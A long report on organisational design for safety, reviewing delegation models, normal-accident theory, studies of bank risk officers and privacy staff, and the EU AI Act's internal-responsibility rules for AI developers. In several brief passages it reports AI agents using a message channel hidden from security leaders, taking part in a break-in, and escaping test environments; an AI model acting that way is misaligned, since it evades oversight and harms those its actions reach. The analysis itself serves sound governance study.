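Delegation wins at 0.9 because headquarters puts less effort into investigating, which is a little worrying. Before subtracting the cost of effort, headquarters gains 0.542 from the projects if it decides and only 0.527 if the division does. If the investigation was a safety check, the company has recorded a loss of knowledge as a saving. The result depends on the two sides being equally good at investigating. Delegating to a division with much better access to the facts could improve the choice of project as well as save headquarters effort.

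### Supervision, vetoes and silence

Aghion and Tirole expect a company's central management to keep decisions that affect several divisions, such as advertising or bargaining with unions, and to delegate those that mostly affect one, such as purchasing. By this reasoning, central management should make decisions about a shared AI model, because a division that wants a change does not bear the full effects on other divisions.

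In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer supervision discourages a division from looking for good projects, because headquarters may reject what it finds. They conclude that headquarters should take on more subordinates than it can comfortably supervise, since overload makes its promise not to interfere believable. That advice seems ill-suited to a safety reviewer. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their case from one in which everyone knows what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, and more checking makes people behave better. Safety work includes both kinds of task. Headquarters can check whether a team ran a required test, and doing so should increase compliance. But researchers looking for unfamiliar dangers may try less hard if they expect headquarters to ignore what they find.

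Delegation can also lead a division to investigate less. Suppose the division already knows of a project that would be worth 0.6 to it but would harm headquarters. In the example with shares of 0.5, a division with full authority can always fall back on this project, so its chance of becoming informed drops to 0.20, compared with 0.29 under central control. Headquarters does not investigate at all, because the division would ignore its advice. Launching a product without further tests could be a fallback of this kind. Aghion and Tirole propose that headquarters ban such a project in advance or keep a veto over it. This is a good argument for a central veto on dangerous releases, even in a company that delegates nearly everything else.

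Adding supervisors may not help. If two supervisors each receive half of headquarters' gain and investigate separately, each relies partly on the other. The chance that at least one of them is informed is then 0.31, compared with 0.43 for a single supervisor. Something similar may have happened when several of Meta's departments approved its chatbot rules. Two supervisors can do better than one if a little checking takes each of them little effort but further checking takes a great deal.

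Central control can also leave headquarters less informed, because a division may keep quiet to prevent headquarters from learning enough to overrule it. In the worked example, the division starts keeping quiet when its share from headquarters' favourite falls below about 0.27. A division that makes the decision itself can talk more freely, so delegation may make headquarters investigate less but hear more from the division, at least where the two disagree strongly. Aghion and Tirole warn that this openness may disappear if the division can use what it knows to bargain for more money.

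### Asking for a report or handing over the decision

Dessein (2000), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, models a division that already knows the facts and a headquarters that can either ask for a report and decide for itself or let the division decide. Headquarters cannot verify the report or commit in advance to how it will respond. Dessein concludes that delegation is better when the difference between the two sides' aims is fairly small compared with headquarters' uncertainty.

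Suppose the right strictness for a safeguard could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The division knows the right value but always prefers a safeguard 0.1 weaker. If the division sets the strictness, the safeguard is 0.1 too weak, so the average squared error is 0.01.

If headquarters asks for a number instead, the division has a reason to understate it. Headquarters knows this, so it doesn't believe exact figures. The most detailed report it can believe is whether the right value is above or below 0.7. It then picks the middle of the reported range, 0.85 if above and 0.35 if below. The dividing line is at 0.7 because a division facing that value wants 0.6, which is equally far from both choices, and so has no reason to lie. Even if the right value is 0.69, headquarters will choose 0.35. The average squared error is about 0.031, about three times as large as under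 delegation.

If the division wanted safeguards 0.3 weaker than headquarters did, headquarters could not believe anything it reported. Headquarters would then do best to choose 0.5 every time, with an average squared error of 0.083, compared with 0.09 under delegation. This comparison may still understate the harm of delegation, because it treats too much and too little protection as equally bad, and the division would always choose too little.

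Dessein finds that keeping a veto over a division's decisions usually makes headquarters worse off unless the conflict of interest between them is extreme. The conflict could well be extreme enough when a division's bonuses depend on a dangerous launch. For milder disagreements, Dessein suggests giving the decision to an intermediary whose aims lie between those of headquarters and the division.

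These predictions assume that headquarters cannot check what the division reports. If central staff can repeat the division's tests, headquarters has much less reason to delegate the decision. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that headquarters also does better to keep the decision if it can limit how precisely the division learns the facts. Limiting information might work for a sales forecast, but a company should not want its staff to know less about a danger.

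### When two divisions must coordinate

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, consider two divisions whose decisions affect each other. Each knows its own local conditions but not the other's. Division 1 earns

π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

Here K₁ is the most Division 1 could earn, d₁ and d₂ are the two divisions' decisions, and θ₁ is the decision that would best suit Division 1's local conditions. The division earns less if its decision fits those conditions badly or differs from Division 2's. The number δ measures how much coordination matters. Division 2 has a matching formula.

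Each manager gives a weight λ to their own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's. A manager with λ = ½ is impartial, and one with λ = 1 is entirely selfish. Headquarters wants the highest total profit. Either the managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions, or they exchange messages and then each make one of the decisions at the same time. Nobody can verify the messages.

Alonso and colleagues show that leaving decisions to division managers can work better than giving them to headquarters, even when coordination is very important. When headquarters decides, it imposes a compromise, so each manager exaggerates local needs to pull the compromise closer. As coordination matters more, headquarters compromises more and managers exaggerate more. Managers who talk directly to each other instead become more honest, since both would suffer from a mismatch.

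With λ = 0.75, raising δ from 1 to 10 increases the share of uncertainty that remains after a report to headquarters from about 7% to 10%, and reduces the share that remains after a message to the other division from about 12% to 10%. Headquarters still learns slightly more than the other division does, but it loses most of its advantage.

The best structure depends on both numbers:

- If λ is above ½ but below 17/28, or about 0.61, the divisions should decide for themselves however much coordination matters.
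- If coordination matters little, they should also decide for themselves, even if their managers are selfish.
- If coordination matters a good deal and the managers are selfish enough, headquarters should decide.

When δ is 1 and λ is 0.6, the average loss, relative to the total variance of local conditions, is 0.420 if the divisions decide and 0.421 if headquarters does. If managers are entirely selfish, the losses are 0.50 and 0.46 respectively. In this example, a company unsure how selfish its managers are would risk much more by delegating wrongly (0.04) than by centralising wrongly (0.001).

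These results assume equal divisions that decide at the same time. In an AI developer, the laboratory usually acts first, and the product groups have to work with the model it has trained. Alonso and colleagues find that a division that moves first does what suits its own interests, knowing that the other must adjust. Headquarters should then decide whenever coordination is important enough, unless the managers are almost impartial. Deimen (2023) finds that central control is often best when the divisions matter equally, but that it can be better to let the better-informed division decide for both, even if less profit depends on it.

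Pay may matter as much as structure, since all the structures work equally well if managers are impartial. Before 1918, General Motors paid its division managers a share of their own division's profits, which gave them little reason to care about the other divisions. It later also based bonuses on the whole company's results and set up committees where divisions exchanged ideas.

BP's exploration business did something similar in the 1990s. It had almost 50 largely independent units, and managers who delivered good results but rarely helped other units tended to stop being promoted. Alonso and colleagues present this as an example of decentralisation supported by balanced incentives. The Deepwater Horizon disaster happened in the same part of BP two years after they published it, so managers who share ideas and care about one another's profits do not necessarily run wells safely.

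### Perrow's dilemma

The economists treat each decision as a single choice, while the sociologist Charles Perrow studied technologies whose parts can affect each other. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes two properties that make such systems dangerous. A system is complex if small failures can interact in ways its designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to others and there is little time or spare capacity to stop them. A system with both properties will eventually have an accident even if everyone does their job, so Perrow called these accidents "normal".

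The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four failures occurred together, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. They followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what was wrong, which saved the rest of the core.

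Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment need authority, because only they can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. The centre needs authority when a system is tightly coupled, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. It may be impossible to give both groups full authority. He saw no clear solution except to redesign the system and accept lower efficiency, and he thought managers usually centralised too much.

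Another group of researchers, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, studied "high-reliability" organisations, which could have had many disasters but rarely did. They emphasised training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level. Weick (1987), in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, used examples from air traffic control and NASA to argue for good communication and appropriate delegation. A strong culture can partly replace central control, because people who have learned the same priorities can act on local knowledge and still work towards the same goals. On an American aircraft carrier, for example, a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can halt landings without asking an officer.

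This answer is convincing where staff practise the same operations every day, but less so for new technology. Perrow also noted that air traffic controllers had made their system less tightly coupled by keeping aircraft further apart, so their success may owe as much to redesign as to culture. Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, and high-reliability theory fit the evidence less well. People often failed to learn from accidents, and the interests of particular groups got in the way of safety.

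But normal accidents are rarer than Perrow's theory might suggest. By Perrow's account, the Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger disasters and the Exxon Valdez oil spill all resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. Better management could have prevented them without solving the dilemma.

AI developers face at least part of the dilemma. Their systems are tightly coupled, because a change to a shared model can affect every product within hours, and even specialists can struggle to understand how a model, its filters and its tools interact. Releasing a model in phases and keeping the old version ready loosens the coupling in the way Perrow recommended. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts resembles the high-reliability approach, since the centre sets the rule in advance and the staff on duty apply it. However, OpenAI's staff have had far less practice with runaway agents than sailors have had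 with aircraft landings.

### Outsiders, rare catastrophes and release dates

The economic models include gains and losses to headquarters and its divisions, but they leave out harm to customers or strangers unless the company has to pay for it. When the models assume that the two sides largely agree, this may mean only that both want to launch. Wells Fargo's chief executive and the head of its retail division agreed on the sales strategy, and it harmed customers. In the worked example with shares of 0.9, some project goes ahead about 56% of the time regardless of who decides, so if all the projects were equally harmful to outsiders, changing who decides would not protect them.

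If the company had to pay for damage, it would take some of this harm into account. But Aghion and Tirole warn that a parent company given too much legal responsibility may sell or spin off risky activities that it could coordinate better itself. Perrow describes another way to avoid the cost. A large reinsurance company earned so much from moving premiums between currencies that it cut its property inspectors and accepted riskier buildings. More of the buildings burned or exploded, which harmed the public, but the company still gained overall.

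Rare catastrophes pose a different difficulty, because the choice of structure then depends on the probability of a disaster and the size of the loss, and nobody can estimate either well. Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that each side gains something from the other's favourite project, and they acknowledge that delegation may be a mistake if a division could sometimes make a disastrous choice. In the worked example with shares of 0.9, headquarters gains only 0.007 by delegating. Suppose that the division's favourite, but not headquarters', carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Headquarters should then keep control if its loss from the disaster would be more than about 75 times the ordinary gain from a project. If the chance is one in a million, the threshold is about 75,000 times that gain.

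A good safety record does little to settle the matter, as the Baker panel warned BP. After the Bhopal chemical leak killed thousands of people in 1984, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. Luck with the wind, the time of day or the number of people nearby had prevented catastrophes.

Aghion and Tirole model competition as a deadline. Headquarters can investigate a division's proposal for as long as it likes, but a better product will eventually make the proposed one obsolete. Suppose headquarters would need two months on average to find a better option, and would earn half as much from the division's proposal as from that option. Ignoring interest, it should stop looking and approve the proposal when two months of the product's life remain. It could investigate a product with a 12-month life for up to 10 months, but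 one with a three-month life for only one month. If it expected to earn 90% as much from the division's proposal, it should approve either product without investigating.

This model's weakness is that it takes the deadline as given. In a race between AI developers, each company's launch shortens the time its competitors think they have. Every headquarters may respond sensibly by checking less, even though all of them would prefer a slower race. Central control offers little protection, because the chief executive may feel the pressure more strongly than anyone in the divisions. A division can also exploit the deadline by submitting a questionable product late, when headquarters has little time to examine it. Aghion and Tirole suggest that headquarters might treat a late proposal as a warning sign and examine it more closely.

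## What studies of decentralised organisations have measured

In the economists' models, the best structure depends on how closely a division's aims match those of headquarters and on which of them has better information. Researchers can rarely observe either in a real company, so they use substitutes, such as a risk officer's pay, the length of a flight or a plant manager's account of which decisions need approval. Which substitute they choose largely determines whether a study measures authority, visibility or neither.

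### Banks with stronger risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether American banks with powerful risk departments did better in the 2008 financial crisis. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the assets in the US banking system in 2007. They used company filings to score each company on six measures for every year from 1994 to 2009. They combined the six measures into a single index without separating authority from visibility, so the second column of the table is an interpretation.

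| Measure | What it mainly indicates |
|---|---|
| The company has a chief risk officer or someone with an equivalent job | Whether a central function exists |
| This person is an executive officer | Authority |
| This person is among the five highest-paid executives | Authority |
| This person's pay as a share of the chief executive's | Authority |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance | Visibility |
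| The committee meets more often than the average one | Visibility |

All six are indirect. High pay suggests that a company values its risk officer, but not that the officer has ever stopped a trade.

The main outcome was the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year, or about 13 days. Across the sample, this was 4.7%. When a company's score was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies), the falls in the following year were 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on the statistical method. An average fall of 4.7% would therefore shrink to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Companies with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

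A cautious bank may both hire a strong risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer may have done little to reduce the bank's risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that suffered badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk departments than other banks over the next decade, and did not strengthen them any faster. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk changes slowly and affects both its lending and its controls.

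To address this, they compared each company with itself over time. They also predicted changes in each company's score from changes at other companies of similar size, because the company's own attitude to risk should not have influenced those changes. Higher scores were still associated with smaller losses. They conclude that a shared cause cannot explain the whole relationship, but accept that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

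Ellul and Yerramilli also replaced the index with two separate measures, the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, smaller losses were associated mainly with better board oversight. This is slight evidence that an informed board matters at least as much as a powerful risk officer. However, neither measure was reliably associated with losses when they compared each company with itself over time.

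Share prices are also a poor guide to harm outside the company. Wells Fargo's employees opened unwanted accounts for years before a settlement made the scandal a serious problem for shareholders.

### A law that required risk officers

A change in the law later allowed a better test of cause and effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee. This arrangement is close to the separate reporting line that Hopkins recommends. Banks had until 2015 to comply.

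*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law required to change with banks that already met its requirements. If the new committees and officers made banks safer, risk should have fallen more in the first group. The study also compared banks somewhat above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks somewhat below it, which did not need a committee.

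*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises the final results of a study of whether new risk committees and officers affected bank risk. The researchers ran 120 versions of their test on data from 2005 to 2018, using five measures of risk, including share-price volatility and bad loans. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the versions, significantly higher in 14%, and not clearly different in the other 83%. The 3% is about what chance alone might produce, so the researchers conclude that the new committees and officers had no significant effect. In the 2019 version of the study, they found that bank risk fell after Dodd-Frank passed, but the new posts did not seem to be the reason.

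The evidence is weaker for risk officers than for committees, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for the second comparison. The researchers also had to identify risk officers by looking for the word "risk" in executives' titles, and they could not tell from the filings whether an officer reported to the chief executive and the committee. The study therefore measures whether the post existed, not how much authority or visibility the officer had.

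This helps to reconcile the two studies. Ellul and Yerramilli counted similar posts, such as chief credit officer, as risk officers, and by that definition every company in their sample had one by 2008. From then on, companies' scores on their index differed because of the officer's rank and pay and the board committee. Perhaps a strong risk officer makes a bank safer while a legal requirement to appoint one does not.

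Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have treated the requirement as a nuisance or appointed people unqualified to find serious problems, and that others may have taken more risk because they trusted their new controls. They cite an earlier study by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, which found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. Pernell and colleagues attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have acted responsibly feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its executives treated appointing a safety chief as a reason to launch faster.

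### New flights to the factory

Heese and Pérez Cavazos (2020), in *When the Boss Comes to Town*, used new direct airline routes to estimate how easier visits from headquarters affect misconduct at factories. A new route makes it easier for headquarters to find out what happens at a factory without changing its formal authority there. Of the studies of older industries, theirs comes closest to isolating the effect of visibility.

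*Corporate Misconduct and Manager Visits*, the researchers' summary in *Strategic Finance*, describes data on 423,599 facilities in the United States from 2000 to 2017, including factories, shops, refineries and mines. Federal agencies had recorded at least one violation at 10,556 of them. The researchers looked for changes that cut the one-way journey from headquarters by at least two hours. In 2006, for example, a new direct flight did this for companies with headquarters in Philadelphia and a facility in Portland, Oregon. The researchers could then compare those Portland facilities with the same companies' facilities in other cities, and with Portland facilities of companies based elsewhere.

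On average, violations fell by only 2% after the journey became shorter, but the penalties for them fell by 23.4%. Heese and Pérez Cavazos infer that managers concentrated on preventing the violations that carried the largest penalties. These were not necessarily the most harmful. Workplace safety and health violations made up 73.5% of all violations but only 12% of penalties by value, while environmental violations made up 10.1% of violations and 59.2% of penalties. The fall in penalties may therefore reflect cuts in pollution more than safer workplaces.

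The effect was concentrated in companies with weak control systems, which suggests that good controls can replace some visits. Broadband internet also reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Apparently, managers learned things in person that they did not learn remotely, or local staff behaved differently when they expected a visitor.

In companies under strong pressure to perform, however, visits increased misconduct. Strategic Finance mentions Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, who made surprise visits to facilities and had a policy of dismissing the lowest-performing 10% of staff. Critics asked whether this emphasis on short-term results had contributed to scandals at the company. Visits from headquarters can make local managers more careful but also more anxious about their targets. At Wells Fargo, more attention from an executive who believed in the sales goals would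 probably have made matters worse.

The study's main weakness is that Heese and Pérez Cavazos did not observe any visits, but assumed that managers travel more when the journey is shorter. They also counted only the violations that regulators found, so the data omit any misconduct that facilities managed to hide. Visiting managers can give orders as well as gather information, so the study does not completely separate the effect of visibility from that of authority.

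Distance between colleagues may matter as well as distance from headquarters. Barrios, Guo and Zhu (2025) studied remote work in *Fraud at a Distance* and concluded that financial misconduct is "a team activity" and sensitive to how a company is organised. If they are right, headquarters needs to know who works closely with whom inside a unit, which the unit's results would not show.

### Plant managers in a recession

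The best evidence for decentralisation comes from a study co-written by Philippe Aghion, who also developed the model of formal and real authority with Tirole. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) examined whether companies did better in the recession after the 2008 crisis if they had already given their plant managers more power.

Two surveys measured how much authority plant managers had. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers in ten countries and asked how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really made decisions on new products, marketing and hiring. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers did not know how well the companies were performing. The US Census Bureau asked similar questions by post and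 provided data on about 8,800 American plants. The surveys measure real authority more directly than any of the bank studies, but they do not measure what headquarters knew.

In the first survey, the researchers compared companies in industries whose exports fell during the recession. Sales fell by about 11.8% a year at the more centralised companies and 8.2% at the more decentralised ones. The gap among the American plants was almost the same, at 3.5 percentage points. In industries whose exports did not fall, the researchers found almost no difference in the first survey. The decentralised companies had no advantage before the recession either, and the gap closed within about five years.

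A recession could favour either central or local control. Headquarters may need to close plants and dismiss staff, which local managers tend to resist, but conditions also change quickly, and local managers usually notice first. DuPont's executives disagreed about this during the depression of 1920–21, when one wanted to appoint a "dictator" and another wanted to give the product divisions more freedom. The company gave the divisions more freedom. Aghion and colleagues found that decentralisation helped most in industries that were quickly dropping old products and adding new ones, which supports the local-knowledge explanation.

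Companies choose their own structure, so the ones that delegated more may have been better in some other way. The researchers answered this partly by comparing plants within the same company that had different amounts of freedom, and the result held. In the American survey, managers reported in 2010 how decisions had been made in 2005, and they may have misremembered. The ten-country survey took place before the recession, so faulty memory cannot explain its similar result.

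The greater problem for safety is that Aghion and colleagues measured success by the growth of sales, productivity, profits and market value. A plant that skipped inspections to fill its orders would have counted as a success. BP's targets for its refinery managers had the same weakness. The study is good evidence that people close to a fast-changing situation make better commercial decisions, but it does not show that they do more to protect other people.

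### Privacy staff inside business units

Privacy work resembles AI safety more than selling factory goods does, because privacy specialists have to influence products that other people design. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, have studied how companies organise it. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had named as leaders. The officers came from nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*.

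Bamberger and Mulligan then extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They carried out "scores of interviews" with privacy officers, engineers, lawyers, campaigners and regulators, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Bamberger, Mulligan talk ‘Privacy on the Ground’* (2016).

In an interview with the legal scholar Daniel Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan described the best arrangement they found. In this hub-and-spoke structure, a senior privacy officer at the hub has access to top management and the board, and privacy is on the board's agenda. Staff inside the business units have most of the expertise and can influence a product throughout its development.

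Bamberger and Mulligan's reason for embedding staff seems to contradict Hopkins. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, they write that daily privacy work requires "trusted insider status, not independence". Staff whom colleagues see as a barrier may not hear about a product until its design is settled. Bamberger and Mulligan worry that a specialist will never find a problem, while Hopkins worries that the local manager can reject the specialist's advice after one is found.

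A company can respond to both by having embedded staff help design the product and giving someone outside the division the right to block it. Bamberger and Mulligan's own model partly separates these roles, because the privacy officer at the centre takes part in the major disputes over the company's values. The link between the two roles is the weak point, because embedded specialists who report colleagues to the centre may soon lose their trust.

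These interviews help explain how a structure works, but they are weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives. The American study included only companies with admired privacy officers, who had an interest in describing their departments favourably. It had no comparison group of badly run departments, which might also have had embedded staff. The ranking of companies was not based on a count of leaks or other harm to customers.

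Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (paperback edition, 2024) reports the strongest corporate privacy practices in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, tended to concentrate on showing that they complied. With only a few countries, many other differences could explain this. Still, Bamberger and Mulligan doubted that a law requiring a chief privacy officer would create good practice on its own, and the later results on bank risk officers support that doubt.

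### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Two interview studies from before the first frontier safety frameworks describe similar work in AI. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Many said their employers acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Responsibility for problems was often unclear, and performance metrics gave employees little credit for responsible AI work. Some did this work on top of their official jobs, as Microsoft's champions still do.

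Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They reported three main obstacles:

- **Launches.** Product teams organised their work around release dates, and ethical concerns had to compete with these.
- **Metrics.** Companies rewarded progress that they could count, and it is hard to put a number on harm that did not happen.
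- **Reorganisations.** Frequent changes to teams broke up the relationships through which ethics staff learned about products.

The third obstacle is reorganisation. Someone without formal authority depends on colleagues who answer questions and mention problems early, and finding those colleagues takes time. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all moved safety or responsibility staff between teams in recent years. Each move may have left those staff less aware of problems, even if the new structure was better than the last.

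Ali and colleagues also found that people who raised ethical problems took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. An individual had to annoy a product manager to apply principles the company had already announced. This could discourage people from raising problems even where a company has a clear escalation procedure. Safety staff have also had a prominent case to consider since the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026, whatever the true reason for them.

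More recent research, such as Jafari Meimandi and colleagues' 2025 study of a multinational, focuses on the organisation rather than the individual and mainly provides evidence about visibility. The earlier interviews provide more evidence about authority and incentives, because many interviewees knew about a problem but could not get anyone to act.

The main weakness of all this work is selection bias. People who agree to discuss their frustrations may be more frustrated than their colleagues, and researchers seldom hear the product manager's side. Some of the objections that managers ignored may have been mistaken. The two older studies deal mostly with fairness, privacy and similar concerns in ordinary products. A specialist who tests whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons now has a published threshold to cite, which should make managers more likely to listen, but the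 pressure to launch has probably grown too.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

The findings about incentives are the most likely to apply to AI developers, because AI product teams, like bank traders and factory managers, know what their superiors reward. The finding that visits increased misconduct under strong pressure is particularly relevant, since the chief executives of AI developers are often the people most anxious to beat a competitor. If such an executive takes a closer interest in a laboratory, the laboratory may become less careful.

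The results on travel times apply less directly to AI developers, since much of their work leaves digital records that the centre could examine remotely. OpenAI's monitors and its Control Room are control systems that might replace visits. But visits remained useful even with broadband, and for weeks OpenAI's agents used a message channel that the leaders of its security response did not know about. Someone from the centre who sat with the testing team might have heard about it in conversation.

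The recession study supports delegating decisions that depend on fast-changing local facts, such as how to respond to a new kind of misuse in one country. It would be a mistake to apply it to model releases, because a plant manager who introduces a bad product mostly damages one plant's sales, whereas a fault in a shared model affects every division that uses it. The study therefore gives no reason to let a division decide alone whether a model is safe enough for the whole company.

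None of the studies measured catastrophes. Ellul and Yerramilli came closest by studying unusually large losses, but the days they counted as worst occurred about 13 times a year. A structure that reduces frequent, moderate losses may do little about a disaster that has never happened before. BP's falling injury rate is a reason not to assume that preventing smaller harms also prevents disasters.

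There are also too few frontier developers to repeat the bank studies. With about a dozen companies, an improvement of 5% to 13% would be almost impossible to distinguish from chance. An outsider could still collect some of the information that Ellul and Yerramilli used, such as whether the head of safety is an executive officer and how often the responsible board committee meets. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk would presumably score low.

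Developers could learn more from their own products, because a company that launches hundreds of AI features a quarter has a much larger sample than any outsider. Meta, for example, could send a random sample of the launches its automated system has approved to independent human reviewers before release, and publish how many serious faults they find. This would be a fairly inexpensive way to measure what the centre misses when it delegates. It would not measure the reviewers' authority, because a reviewer who can delay a minor feature may be unable to stop the company's next flagship model.

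## Legal duties and proposed designs for internal responsibility

The Dodd-Frank Act required large American banks to have a risk officer and a board risk committee. The EU's more detailed rules for AI developers set out four kinds of responsibility, suggest who should hold each, and keep one of them away from the executives who build or sell the models.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies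 would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, to give those people enough resources and to promote a healthy "risk culture". The levels are the board, the executives, the operational teams and any internal or external auditors. The table shows the arrangement the Code recommends.

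| Responsibility | What it covers | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, who assign narrower duties to their managers |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management, checking on it and assessing risks | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
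| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help where appropriate |

A company that follows this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, can presume that it has assigned responsibilities properly. A company with a different structure has to show that it has done so. Small companies may do less, for example by making one board member responsible for oversight.

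The rule on the monitoring executive resembles Hopkins's separate reporting line, but it applies only at the top of the company. The Code does not specify whether safety staff inside a product division should report to the chief risk officer or to the head of the division. It lists "sufficient independence" for people who assess risk only as one example of a healthy culture.

Commitment 8 also does not give the chief risk officer a veto. Elsewhere in the Code, signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but each company can choose who makes that decision. A developer could therefore comply even if its chief risk officer, like Michael Loughlin at Wells Fargo, could persuade and appeal but not give orders.

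The Code does more to help central staff see what is happening inside divisions. The resources a company must provide include people, money, computing power and access to information. Central staff who cannot see a division's test results, or lack the computing power to repeat the tests, have to trust the division's account. The Code also suggests anonymous surveys of whether employees feel able to raise concerns. A survey can show that employees in a division with no complaints are afraid to make them, when managers might otherwise take the lack of complaints as a good sign.

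Signatories must describe how they allocate responsibility in their safety framework and give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy. The public may get only a summary. The AI Office may therefore know who belongs to Google's unnamed "governance function", even though outsiders do not.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company with poor visibility into what its models do may report late without missing a deadline. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in about a week after it happened, so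 a five-day period would have begun only then. The Code seems to recognise this problem. It warns that information about an incident is often scattered or lost before a company notices it, and asks signatories to keep records in advance.

### Who has signed, and what the EU has enforced

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance another way. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

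The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

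The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not list internal responsibility among the main subjects, although the AI Office could ask about it later.

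The safety requests followed incidents in which models got out of their test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise. A spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission is building its own test environments, and in extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. In late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a fine or an order to change a developer's internal structure.

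The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel for people with inside knowledge of a developer, as the Code's lead drafters had asked. An engineer who suspects that a product division failed to pass on a warning can send it to the regulator and answer follow-up questions without giving a name. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a second channel for companies that build products on another developer's model and suspect that developer of breaking the rules. Both channels could help the regulator learn things that a developer's central management does not know.

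The AI Office may not have enough staff to examine all this information. When the Commission published the Code, the lead drafters recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team responsible for the Act to 200. They warned that existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the frontier.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave much more of the internal structure to the developer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law.

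| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
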